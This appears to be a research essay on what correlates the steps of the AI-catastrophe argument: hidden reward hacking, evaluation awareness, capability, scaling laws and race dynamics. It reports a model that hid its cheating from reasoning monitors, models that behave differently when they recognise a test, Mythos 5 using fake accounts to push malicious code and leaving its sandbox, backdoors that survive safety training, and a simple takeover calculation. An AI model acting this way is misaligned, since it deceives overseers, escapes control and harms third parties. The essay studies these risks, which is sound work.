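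Two of the shared conditions could mislead testers as well as trainers. If judging work is as hard as doing it, people who test the finished system will have the same trouble as those who rated it in training. And a system that pretends to be aligned during training has strong reason to keep pretending during tests. Dung and Mai left testing and monitoring out of their analysis, so they did not measure this overlap, but the overlap suggests that extra tests would add less protection than their success rate on ordinary flaws implies.

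The table does not show how strongly the failures are correlated. Its entries are judgements rather than measurements, and they do not distinguish remote possibilities from likely ones. For example, if judging stays much easier than doing, the four methods that rely on this could all work.

### Google's penalty and what it hid

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice bad intentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning too. The run was small and did not contribute to any product.

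Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

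Someone searching the model's reasoning for such words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the frequency of those words stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

This is a fairly clear example of training that both creates a failure and hides it. Google cites this run as an example of why it does not intentionally penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers therefore have some control over concealment. Part of the link between misalignment and deployment comes from how they train their systems, and they could weaken it even if alignment stayed just as hard.

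### Looking inside the models

Written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody penalises it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models, explains that models do more and more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Mythos 5.2, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

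The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. It now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One such tool translates internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe this activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Using the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. According to OpenAI, such awareness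 has already affected the results of alignment tests, and it seems to increase with capability.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is more encouraging. The company, which sells interpretability tools, found a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating and built detectors that can pick it up in real time. Failures that don't show in a model's answers may therefore still be detectable from its internals.

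These tools could give testers a different set of blind spots, which the reviewers in the earlier example lacked. But Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that even if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, the deception could be in the remaining 0.1%. Internal monitors can make silent failures rarer, but a clean reading does not prove there are none. If developers train models to satisfy the monitors, the models might learn to evade those too.

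### If alignment is fairly easy

Alignment might need little more than careful use of current methods. Carlsmith expects strong selection against visible power-seeking, which might also remove the habit of considering such plans. Evolution did not select for less interest in power, so human ambition may be a poor guide to what training can achieve. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Carlsmith's report, suggested that most people rarely think about murder as a way to get what they want, perhaps because they were brought up not to. Carlsmith replied that murder rarely serves people's goals anyway. He called it a "delicate dance" to produce a system that understands how useful power would be for its goals but consistently ignores this.

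Some experiments support the optimists. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes two models trained in a way that reliably led to *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how training measures success. The models also cheated in some other settings, but they missed obvious shortcuts and generally did not try very hard. The paper reports basically no other misalignment. Dung and Mai cite a less reassuring result, in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in many unrelated areas. Nobody can yet reliably predict when bad habits learned in training will spread.

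Google DeepMind's informal study *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from its initial training on large amounts of data and its later training on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, seemed to matter much less. If this is true of other models, the incentives Baum describes may influence a model's character less than one would fear. This finding would be less reassuring if companies came to rely much more on reinforcement learning.

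If alignment is easy because human feedback captures what people want, both steps become less dangerous. Fewer systems would be misaligned, and tests based on the same feedback would be more likely to catch those that are. Developers would also deploy more systems, because more would be trustworthy, but most of these deployments would be harmless.

Good test results are weak evidence that alignment is easy. In the earlier example, a system passes its tests 91% of the time if alignment is easy and failures are blatant, 94% of the time if alignment is hard and failures are silent, and 46% of the time if alignment is hard and failures are blatant. Someone who thought all three cases equally likely would, after seeing a system pass, give them probabilities of about 39%, 41% and 20%. A pass makes the third case less likely, but it barely helps distinguish the first case, which is the safest, from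 the second, which is the most dangerous.

Even if alignment is easy, developers can fail at it if they stop checking their systems. Carlsmith mentioned "cases where alignment is easy but we mess up anyway" in his reply to Soares. If developers in the easy world trusted their systems enough to skip the tests, the share of systems that were both misaligned and deployed would rise from 1% to 10%.

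## Capability level

The fourth driver, capability level, is how well the most advanced systems at a given time perform the tasks that confer power. A flaw that every test misses does little harm in a system that can do very little. More capable systems are more useful as agents, have more ways to do harm if their goals are flawed, and may be harder to correct.

On a graph of capability against time, timelines refer to when the curve crosses a dangerous level, takeoff speed to how steeply it rises, and capability level to its height on a given date. Suppose in one future, developers build APS systems in 2028 and then make little progress. In another, they build them in 2031 and have far more capable ones a year later. In 2033, the second future has the higher capability level, despite its longer timeline. Capability level matters most when people are deciding whether to deploy a system or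 trying to correct one.

### More useful agents

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect AI that plans in pursuit of objectives. Planning is useful for many tasks that people care about, such as running experiments or selling products. The most efficient training methods may produce agents even for tasks that don't need them. Planning could also appear by accident in a system trained for something else, such as predicting text. He puts the most weight on usefulness, which is also the reason most clearly tied to capability. A weak system's plans are not worth following, and as AI gets faster and more sophisticated, human supervision slows it down more.

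He has reservations, though, because he thinks people have a quite poor record of predicting that AI would need the same abilities as humans to do a task. Self-driving cars, for example, drive with little understanding of what is going on around them. A company could also automate a chief executive's planning with several systems that are not agents. One might propose plans, another predict the earnings from each, and a third predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical. The combination would still behave like an agent, but people could do some of these tasks themselves, including the oversight.

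Customers may not want the strongest kind of agent. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes "weak pseudo-agents", which pursue a goal in familiar circumstances but don't take every opportunity to advance it. If stronger agents have costly side effects, the most profitable level of agency is below the maximum. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

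Grace also imagined that most demand might be for tools like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything. That scenario looks dated now that companies deploy agents on long, multi-step tasks. The narrower point still holds, because an agent can finish a long programming task without any interest in controlling other things that might help.

### More options for a flawed goal

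How much power people seek depends on how easily they can get it, as well as on what they want. In Carlsmith's example, most people would not devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. New skills can also lead people to seek more power. Someone who learns to hack into bank accounts is more likely to consider doing it, even if their goals have not changed.

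Suppose a system with a flawed goal values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation with people at 20, and a failed takeover at 0. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. A system with a 5% chance will cooperate, while a more capable one with the same goal and a 30% chance will attempt a takeover. Good behaviour from the first system would therefore be weak evidence of how the second would behave.

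Thorstad argues that goals go wrong in fewer ways as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. In one experiment, a simple agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. A current language model can easily explain why that is a mistake. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, already far from the best model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

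But a model can answer a question correctly and still do the wrong thing during a task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in simulated versions of a cybersecurity test. The model frequently attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

Even if goals become more accurate, they may not do so quickly enough. Grace thinks training on more data brings a system's values closer to the intended ones, unless the system learns to fake them. Small errors might then be harmless, because the right incentives can keep agents with somewhat different values in line. But Grace also expects incentives to work on a narrower range of values when the agent is more capable. The risk of misalignment rises with capability if this range shrinks faster than the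 errors do, and Thorstad's examples concern only the errors.

### Resisting correction

A business owner can safely hire a contractor who cares only about money, by paying for the work and keeping the company's bank account out of reach. Carlsmith points out that this depends on the contractor's abilities. A good enough hacker could get into the account anyway, and someone good enough at avoiding detection would have less reason not to steal. People will try to control AI systems in the same way, by limiting what they can do and penalising misbehaviour, but both methods become less effective as the systems become more capable.

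A bridge collapse is over in minutes, but a misaligned system that can copy itself may become harder to stop the longer it runs, so people have less room to learn by trial and error. Carlsmith compares such a system to an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory.

Overseers can use better AI too, so correction probably depends more on the capability gap between a system and whatever is monitoring it than on the system's own capability. If a rise in capability gives every developer stronger monitors, that gap could stay the same, as long as the monitors are not misaligned themselves.

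### What the first premise already assumes

The definition of an APS system includes advanced capability, so anyone who assumes that such systems exist has already assumed part of the third effect. Counting that part again would be an error caused by overlapping definitions.

Suppose the best systems have a 40% chance of staying below the APS threshold, a 30% chance of being just above it and a 30% chance of being far above it. If a misaligned system is in use, the probability that people fail to correct it is 5%, 20% and 60% in these three cases. The overall probability of failure is then 26%, but it rises to 40% among futures with APS systems. That increase comes entirely from assuming the first premise. The 40% already accounts for how powerful APS systems are, so a forecaster who has assumed the premise should not raise the number again for that reason.

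The differences above the threshold still matter. Suppose misalignment has a probability of 30% just above it and 50% far above it, or 40% on average. Misalignment and missed correction then occur together in 18% of futures with APS systems, compared with the 16% given by multiplying 40% by 40%. This dependence adds two percentage points, which is much less than the jump from 26% to 40%.

If the capability threshold were higher, more of the dependence between steps would follow from the definition. Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold low, and says that some systems above it might not be very threatening, even in aggregate. "APS system" therefore covers a wide range of capability, and forecasters have to choose which part of it to imagine. Someone who pictures a modest system when estimating whether people will build one, and a superintelligence when estimating whether they can stop it,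 will get an overall probability that is too high.

### Superhuman at one science

Imagine an AI that plans, understands its strategic situation, and is far better than any person at cancer research, but has ordinary abilities at everything else. It counts as an APS system because scientific research is one of the tasks that confer power. Hospitals and drug companies would want it. Its goals could be wrong, and it might still look attractive to deploy. But if it misbehaved, people could probably switch it off, because it would be no better than an average person at hacking, persuasion or strategy. So the step about building APS systems holds for this AI, and the steps about misalignment and deployment may hold, but the step about people failing to correct it probably doesn't.

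Carlsmith thinks such a system would be much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. He doesn't think specialised systems are safe in general, since one skilled at biology could design a virus, and one skilled at hacking could spread to many computers. The choice of science matters too, because a system that was superhuman only at AI research could build a successor with all the abilities it lacked.

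"Capability level" is therefore better treated as several variables than as one.

| Ability | Step it mainly affects | Level in the cancer researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the job that customers pay for | Building | Superhuman |
| Finding unexpected ways to reach a goal | Misalignment | Superhuman in the laboratory, ordinary elsewhere |
| Recognising and passing tests | Deployment | Ordinary |
| Hacking, persuasion and strategy | Missed correction | Ordinary |

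These abilities link the steps only if they tend to rise together. Suppose each of three steps depends on a different ability, and each ability has a 50% chance of being high. A step has an 80% probability if its ability is high and 20% if it is low. If the three abilities are always high or low together, the probability that all three steps happen is 26%. If the abilities are independent, it is 12.5%, the same as if the steps were unrelated.

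It matters whether companies build general or specialised systems. Carlsmith notes that developers can optimise a specialised system more heavily for its task, which is why a phone's camera is worse than the best separate camera. But people still carry phones because one device is more convenient than several. General systems also adapt better when the work changes and are easier to coordinate. A group of specialised systems that worked together well enough could behave like one general agent.

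Training methods may determine whether one variable can represent capability. Developers gave GPT-3 broad abilities by training it to predict text and only then adapted it to tasks such as coding. If that remains the cheapest approach, a company that wants a model to program better will also tend to get one that is better at hacking and at recognizing when it is being tested. One variable would then be a fair approximation for the leading language models, though not for all AI.

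### How much harder larger models are to align

Larger models are harder to align in some ways but not others. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier studies. In some, larger models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and easier to corrupt with bad training data. In others, they were better at judging how likely their answers were to be right. Several comparisons of how easily users can trick models into breaking their rules found no clear trend with size.

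Canale measures the effort needed to bring a given problem down to a fixed level, and models it as:

B = a × N^α

N is the size of the model, a stand-in for capability, and α measures how quickly the effort grows. If developers' safety budgets grow in proportion to N, safety work takes up a shrinking share of the budget when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1.

| Problem | α | Effort for a model ten times as large |
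|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Risky attitudes in answers to questions | 0.48 | 3 times |
| Attacks that fool simple classifiers | 0.60 | 4 times |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 0.89 (very uncertain) | 8 times |

All of these slopes are below 1, which is somewhat reassuring. But the models had at most 72 billion parameters, and for the first two problems the slope approached 1 at the larger sizes. The experiments also included a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger activates. Researchers who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor with at most a few hundred examples. When they did safety training without knowing the trigger, the backdoor remained in four of the five model sizes.

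Canale also proves that results from small models can be misleadingly encouraging when the effort required by different problems grows at different rates. Suppose one problem takes 100 × √n units of effort and another takes n^1.5, where n is the size relative to the smallest model. The first tenfold increase in size makes the total effort 3.4 times as large, because most of the effort still goes to the slower-growing problem. The fourth tenfold increase makes it 29 times as large.

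### Coherent goals or a hot mess

Disempowering humanity would probably take a long series of actions that all serve the same goal. If more capable systems have more coherent goals, a flaw in those goals becomes more dangerous. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offers evidence that more capable systems do have more coherent goals. It asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles were much rarer in larger models, and made up less than 1% of cases in the largest.

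In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) gave models a harder test based on the same outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one. The table gives the share of comparisons in which models from the GPT-5.4 family met this standard across all seven versions.

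| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The standard is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure. Even so, the largest model did worse than the mid-sized one, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning made more difference than size, and developers can add it to models of any size.

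*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines models' mistakes instead of their preferences. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time shows *bias*, which resembles consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. Error that comes from answers changing between attempts is *variance*, which resembles an industrial accident. The paper defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. Incoherence rose in every setting tested as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. As model size increased, incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

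Variance can make up a larger share of a larger model's error even when that model behaves less randomly overall. If a small model's error consists of 10 units of bias and 10 of variance, and a large model's consists of 2 and 6, incoherence rises from 50% to 75% although both kinds of error have fallen. The large model makes the dangerous kind of mistake, bias, only a fifth as often.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence comes from tasks with a clear right answer, such as multiple-choice questions and programming problems that tests can check. They acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve, because a capable model learns the wrong target accurately. Their experiments mostly leave out this case, which matters most for the catastrophe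 argument. The frontier models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are also several generations old.

### Recognising tests

A misaligned system can hide more easily if it can tell when people are testing it, and recognising a test does not require much intelligence. Carlsmith recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the ones that had sped up. The organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stop reproducing there. When Ofria randomised the test, they evolved to hold back part of the time, and some still passed.

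Larger language models are better at distinguishing tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability follows a power law in model size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and real use in all six models it examined.

The way models recognize tests also changes with scale. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small models whether a prompt was a test and had them explain their answers. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters relied on superficial clues, such as multiple-choice formatting or obviously invented names, in over 90% of their reasoning. At around 12 billion parameters this fell to about 60%, and the models more often remembered a known test or worked out why someone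 might be asking. Rewriting the prompts changed the answer 56% of the time for a 4-billion-parameter model and 40.5% of the time for a 12-billion-parameter model in the same family. Testers can remove superficial clues fairly easily, but disguising the whole purpose of a test is much harder.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a frontier model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. One outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

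A model can notice a test without acting differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a stricter measure, the share of Anthropic's audit transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. It was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) cites research in which models behaved more safely when they recognised a test, and the effect was larger in larger models.

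### Mythos 5 and its successors

In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

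Mythos 5 pursued its assigned goal coherently and competently, but by means that nobody had approved. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation, the model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its victims were part of the simulation. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was a particularly clear case.

Capability alone does not seem to drive such behaviour, because the next models were not worse. Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an enclosed environment meant to isolate a system. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 is more capable than its predecessors, and tentatively agrees with Anthropic that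 the risk from its misalignment is low.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are more aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). By a rough calculation, the second explanation would require Mythos 5.2 to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios for the rate of rule-breaking to fall from Mythos 5's 39% to 3.1%. This assumes that newer models never break the rules when they suspect a test and otherwise break them as often as Mythos 5 did.

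The 96% figure is high enough for that, but it includes every case where the model considered the possibility. If awareness affects behaviour only 43% of the time, the rate should have fallen to about 22%. For Opus 5.5, where awareness affects behaviour 36% of the time, it should have fallen to about 25%. These figures come from different tests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that better training caused much of the fall. Developers can apparently make a more capable model behave better, at least where they know what to look for.

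### The best-supported effect

The first effect has the clearest evidence, because companies are already deploying agents, but it now adds little correlation between the steps. Suppose capability is equally likely to be high or low, and people build powerful agents with probability 99% if it is high and 95% if it is low. Suppose also that the probability of missed correction is 60% if capability is high and 20% if it is low. By the formula for a common cause, the probability that both steps happen is then 0.25 × 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, higher than if they were independent.

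The second effect has the weakest support. More options make a flawed goal more dangerous, but the flaws may shrink, and the sandbox results show that misbehaviour can fall sharply while capability rises.

The third effect is the best supported of those that can still link the steps. Larger models recognise tests more often and from subtler clues, which could help a misaligned model get through both pre-deployment tests and later investigations. If high capability raises its chance of passing from 50% to 80%, the same formula gives 3 percentage points for deployment and missed correction, more than seven times the figure for the first effect. The evidence is mostly about whether people would notice a problem. The claim that a capable system could also defeat people who had noticed one still rests mainly on arguments like Carlsmith's.

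## Race intensity among developers and states

Better training and better tests protect people only if developers take the time to use them. Race intensity is how much a developer or government expects to lose by finishing second, and a large expected loss gives it a reason to hurry. In theory, a more intense race makes all four steps more likely, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

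### Intensity and the number of competitors

A race between two competitors can be more intense than a race among twenty, because intensity depends partly on how much each competitor stands to lose by falling behind. Two governments have a huge amount at stake if each expects the winner to dominate the loser. Twenty companies that expect to share a growing market lose little by launching a few months late.

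Having more developers raises the risk even without a race. Carlsmith points out that as more actors become able to build APS systems, it becomes more likely that at least one is overconfident, careless or unusually willing to gamble. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%, and a race would increase it further by raising each developer's chance.

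Competitors respond to the loss they believe they face, and that belief may be wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argued that the United States and China were not yet racing to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers let anyone download many of the best models. But a government that wrongly believes its rival is racing will still hurry, and the rival may start racing in response.

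### Effects on the four steps

A company might be content with specialised tools until it fears that a rival's agents will outperform them. It then has more reason to build agents, and to build them sooner, so racing can also shorten timelines.

Time spent on alignment leaves developers less time to make systems more capable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that faster development also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

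Carlsmith's list of reasons to deploy a doubtful system includes keeping up with a competitor and stopping someone else from deploying first. He describes a feedback loop in which one developer accepts more risk to stay ahead, its rivals do the same, and the first then has to accept even more. If some developers refuse to take these risks, the least cautious developers may end up with the most powerful systems.

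A developer that withdraws a system or pauses training after a failure gives up part of its lead. Tests are also less useful in a race, because learning that a system is dangerous does little good if competitive pressure prevents the developer from stopping.

Rivalry can also make the building step less likely, since it gives states a reason to stop each other. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose *mutually assured AI malfunction*, in which each state threatens to sabotage any project that aims at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this would probably work only for a while, because better algorithms will eventually let developers manage without huge data centres that are easy to attack. The arrangement could also lead to a war.

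Suppose an intense race has a 50% probability. The probabilities of misalignment, deployment and missed correction are 50%, 80% and 60% with the race, and 30%, 50% and 40% without it. If the three are otherwise independent, the probability that all of them happen is 15%, compared with 13% from multiplying their overall probabilities. The gap is small because the race has a moderate effect on each step. Some competition is already known to exist, so the remaining uncertainty is about how intense it will become.

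### Trading safety for speed

The best-known formal model of such a race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The model has four main quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- s is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
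- e is the teams' *enmity* towards each other, from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team gets 0 from a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity therefore measures race intensity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

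The upper limit μ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, while capabilities can differ by up to ten. If μ is 0.1, the outcome depends almost entirely on precautions.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s in equilibrium, so each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the extra chance is worth (ε/μ) × se. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its precautions when the gain equals the cost:

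se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) affect this probability only through their product, so doubling either has the same effect.

In the second version, each team knows only its own capability. More capable teams are more careful, and a team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

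In the third case, every team has full information, and the leader's level of precaution, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could win by cutting its own precautions to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e. This limit is low when the lead is narrow and the rival is hostile, so the leader can take almost no precautions without giving the rival a reason to overtake.

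These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity between teams always makes disaster less likely, unless the risk is already zero. Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has to gamble to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has to gamble to stay ahead.

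More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

Nobody has measured μ or e for real developers, so the percentages show only the direction of each effect. The model also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe if it accepts the delay, which is false if alignment is intrinsically hard. Because a single choice covers both alignment work and the decision to deploy, the model cannot show which of the two racing harms more. It also leaves out correction, since the game ends with the first AI.

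### The suicide region

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fear of disaster restrains every team to some extent. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which it restrains nobody. Two players can each deploy an AI worth V, which turns out to be aligned with probability π. If it is misaligned, the catastrophe costs both players D, no matter who deployed it. Deployment costs I, and the player who comes second gets a share S of the AI's value. The expected payoffs are:

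Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. If S is below one half, leading is better whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). When V lies between these two values, a player deploys at an expected loss to avoid the larger loss of coming second. Tan calls this range the *suicide region*.

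Suppose I = 1, S = 0, π = 0.5 and D = 10. The suicide region runs from V = 2 to V = 12. At V = 6, a player expects a payoff of −3 from deploying and −5 from letting the rival deploy. If D rises to 100, these payoffs become −48 and −50, so going first is still better by 2, and the region extends to V = 102. In both cases, each player would get 0 if neither deployed.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that holds back normally survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason not to strike first. In the AI race, a player who waits still suffers the catastrophe if the rival's system is misaligned.

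Fear can even speed up the race if each player thinks it is the more careful one. If a player in the example gives its own system a 50% chance of being aligned and the rival's 40%, going first becomes more attractive by 0.1 × D, which is 1 if D is 10 and 10 if D is 100. Tan says the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified their own haste in roughly this way.

The result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that otherwise nobody does. Going first is then better only if q is above 60% when D is 10, or above 96% when D is 100. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again once there is a reasonable chance that the rival will hold back.

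This is also the main difference between Tan's model and an earlier one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the gain from moving first. Tan replies that their players decide before the race has begun, whereas in Tan's model the rival is already accelerating.

Tan gives three other conditions under which the result fails:

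- The leader can verify that its rival is far behind. It then has time to wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself. But Tan expects a sprint once both sides can see that the finish is near.
- The deployer alone pays an extra penalty for an unsafe deployment, which does not cancel out.
- The players share the prize. With an equal split, there is no reason to go first. In the example with D = 10, a share of about 45% for the second player is enough to delay deployment until it benefits the two players as a whole.

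### Regulation and liability

Pharmaceutical companies also gain a lot by being first, but Carlsmith notes that they do not race to the bottom on safety. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have raised the minimum level of safety high enough. Unsafe products can be very expensive. By one estimate he cites, Boeing's 737 MAX crashes cost about $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders.

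The comparison is weaker for a catastrophe after which no court could award damages. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The penalty would have to be 2D to reflect both players' losses, and no company or government could pay that if D is the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller penalty would still make developers wait longer before deploying.

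Drug regulation works because an authority can keep every company's untested products off the market. A national regulator could do the same for rival AI companies in its own country. No such authority has power over both the United States and China, so the comparison with drug regulation applies much better to races between companies than to races between states.

### Whether racing pays

Advocates of racing often picture it as a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version, each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

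They lower two of these numbers. The number for mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and alignment research addresses only one of them. The others include war to prevent a rival from getting AGI, and a small group using aligned AI to seize power. Preventing these requires laws, agreements and political trust, which take time to build.

The payoff for being the only side to race falls from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Domination might require a very large lead, and a rival could steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centres. AI companies are rated at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, while stopping the best-resourced states requires level 5.

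With the new numbers, racing no longer has an advantage if the rival is certain to hold back, since both choices give 3. If the rival races, racing still gives 1 and holding back gives 0, so a player with any doubt about the rival would still race, unless its own choice affects what the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does. If the rival is 90% likely to race when the player does, racing has an expected payoff of 1.2, and holding back is better if it lowers that probability below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race, partly because human extinction might be much worse than losing.

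The people who decide on deployment would be among the victims. Carlsmith sees this as an important difference from climate change, where those who emit carbon bear little of the harm. But a single deployment may add only a little risk, and he notes that many people have risked their lives for power, glory or their country. Personal fear is most likely to slow a race if each side thinks its own restraint would make a difference, as in the example with q.

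### Commitments that depend on rivals

The clearest evidence that competition affects developers' decisions comes from the rules they set for themselves. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

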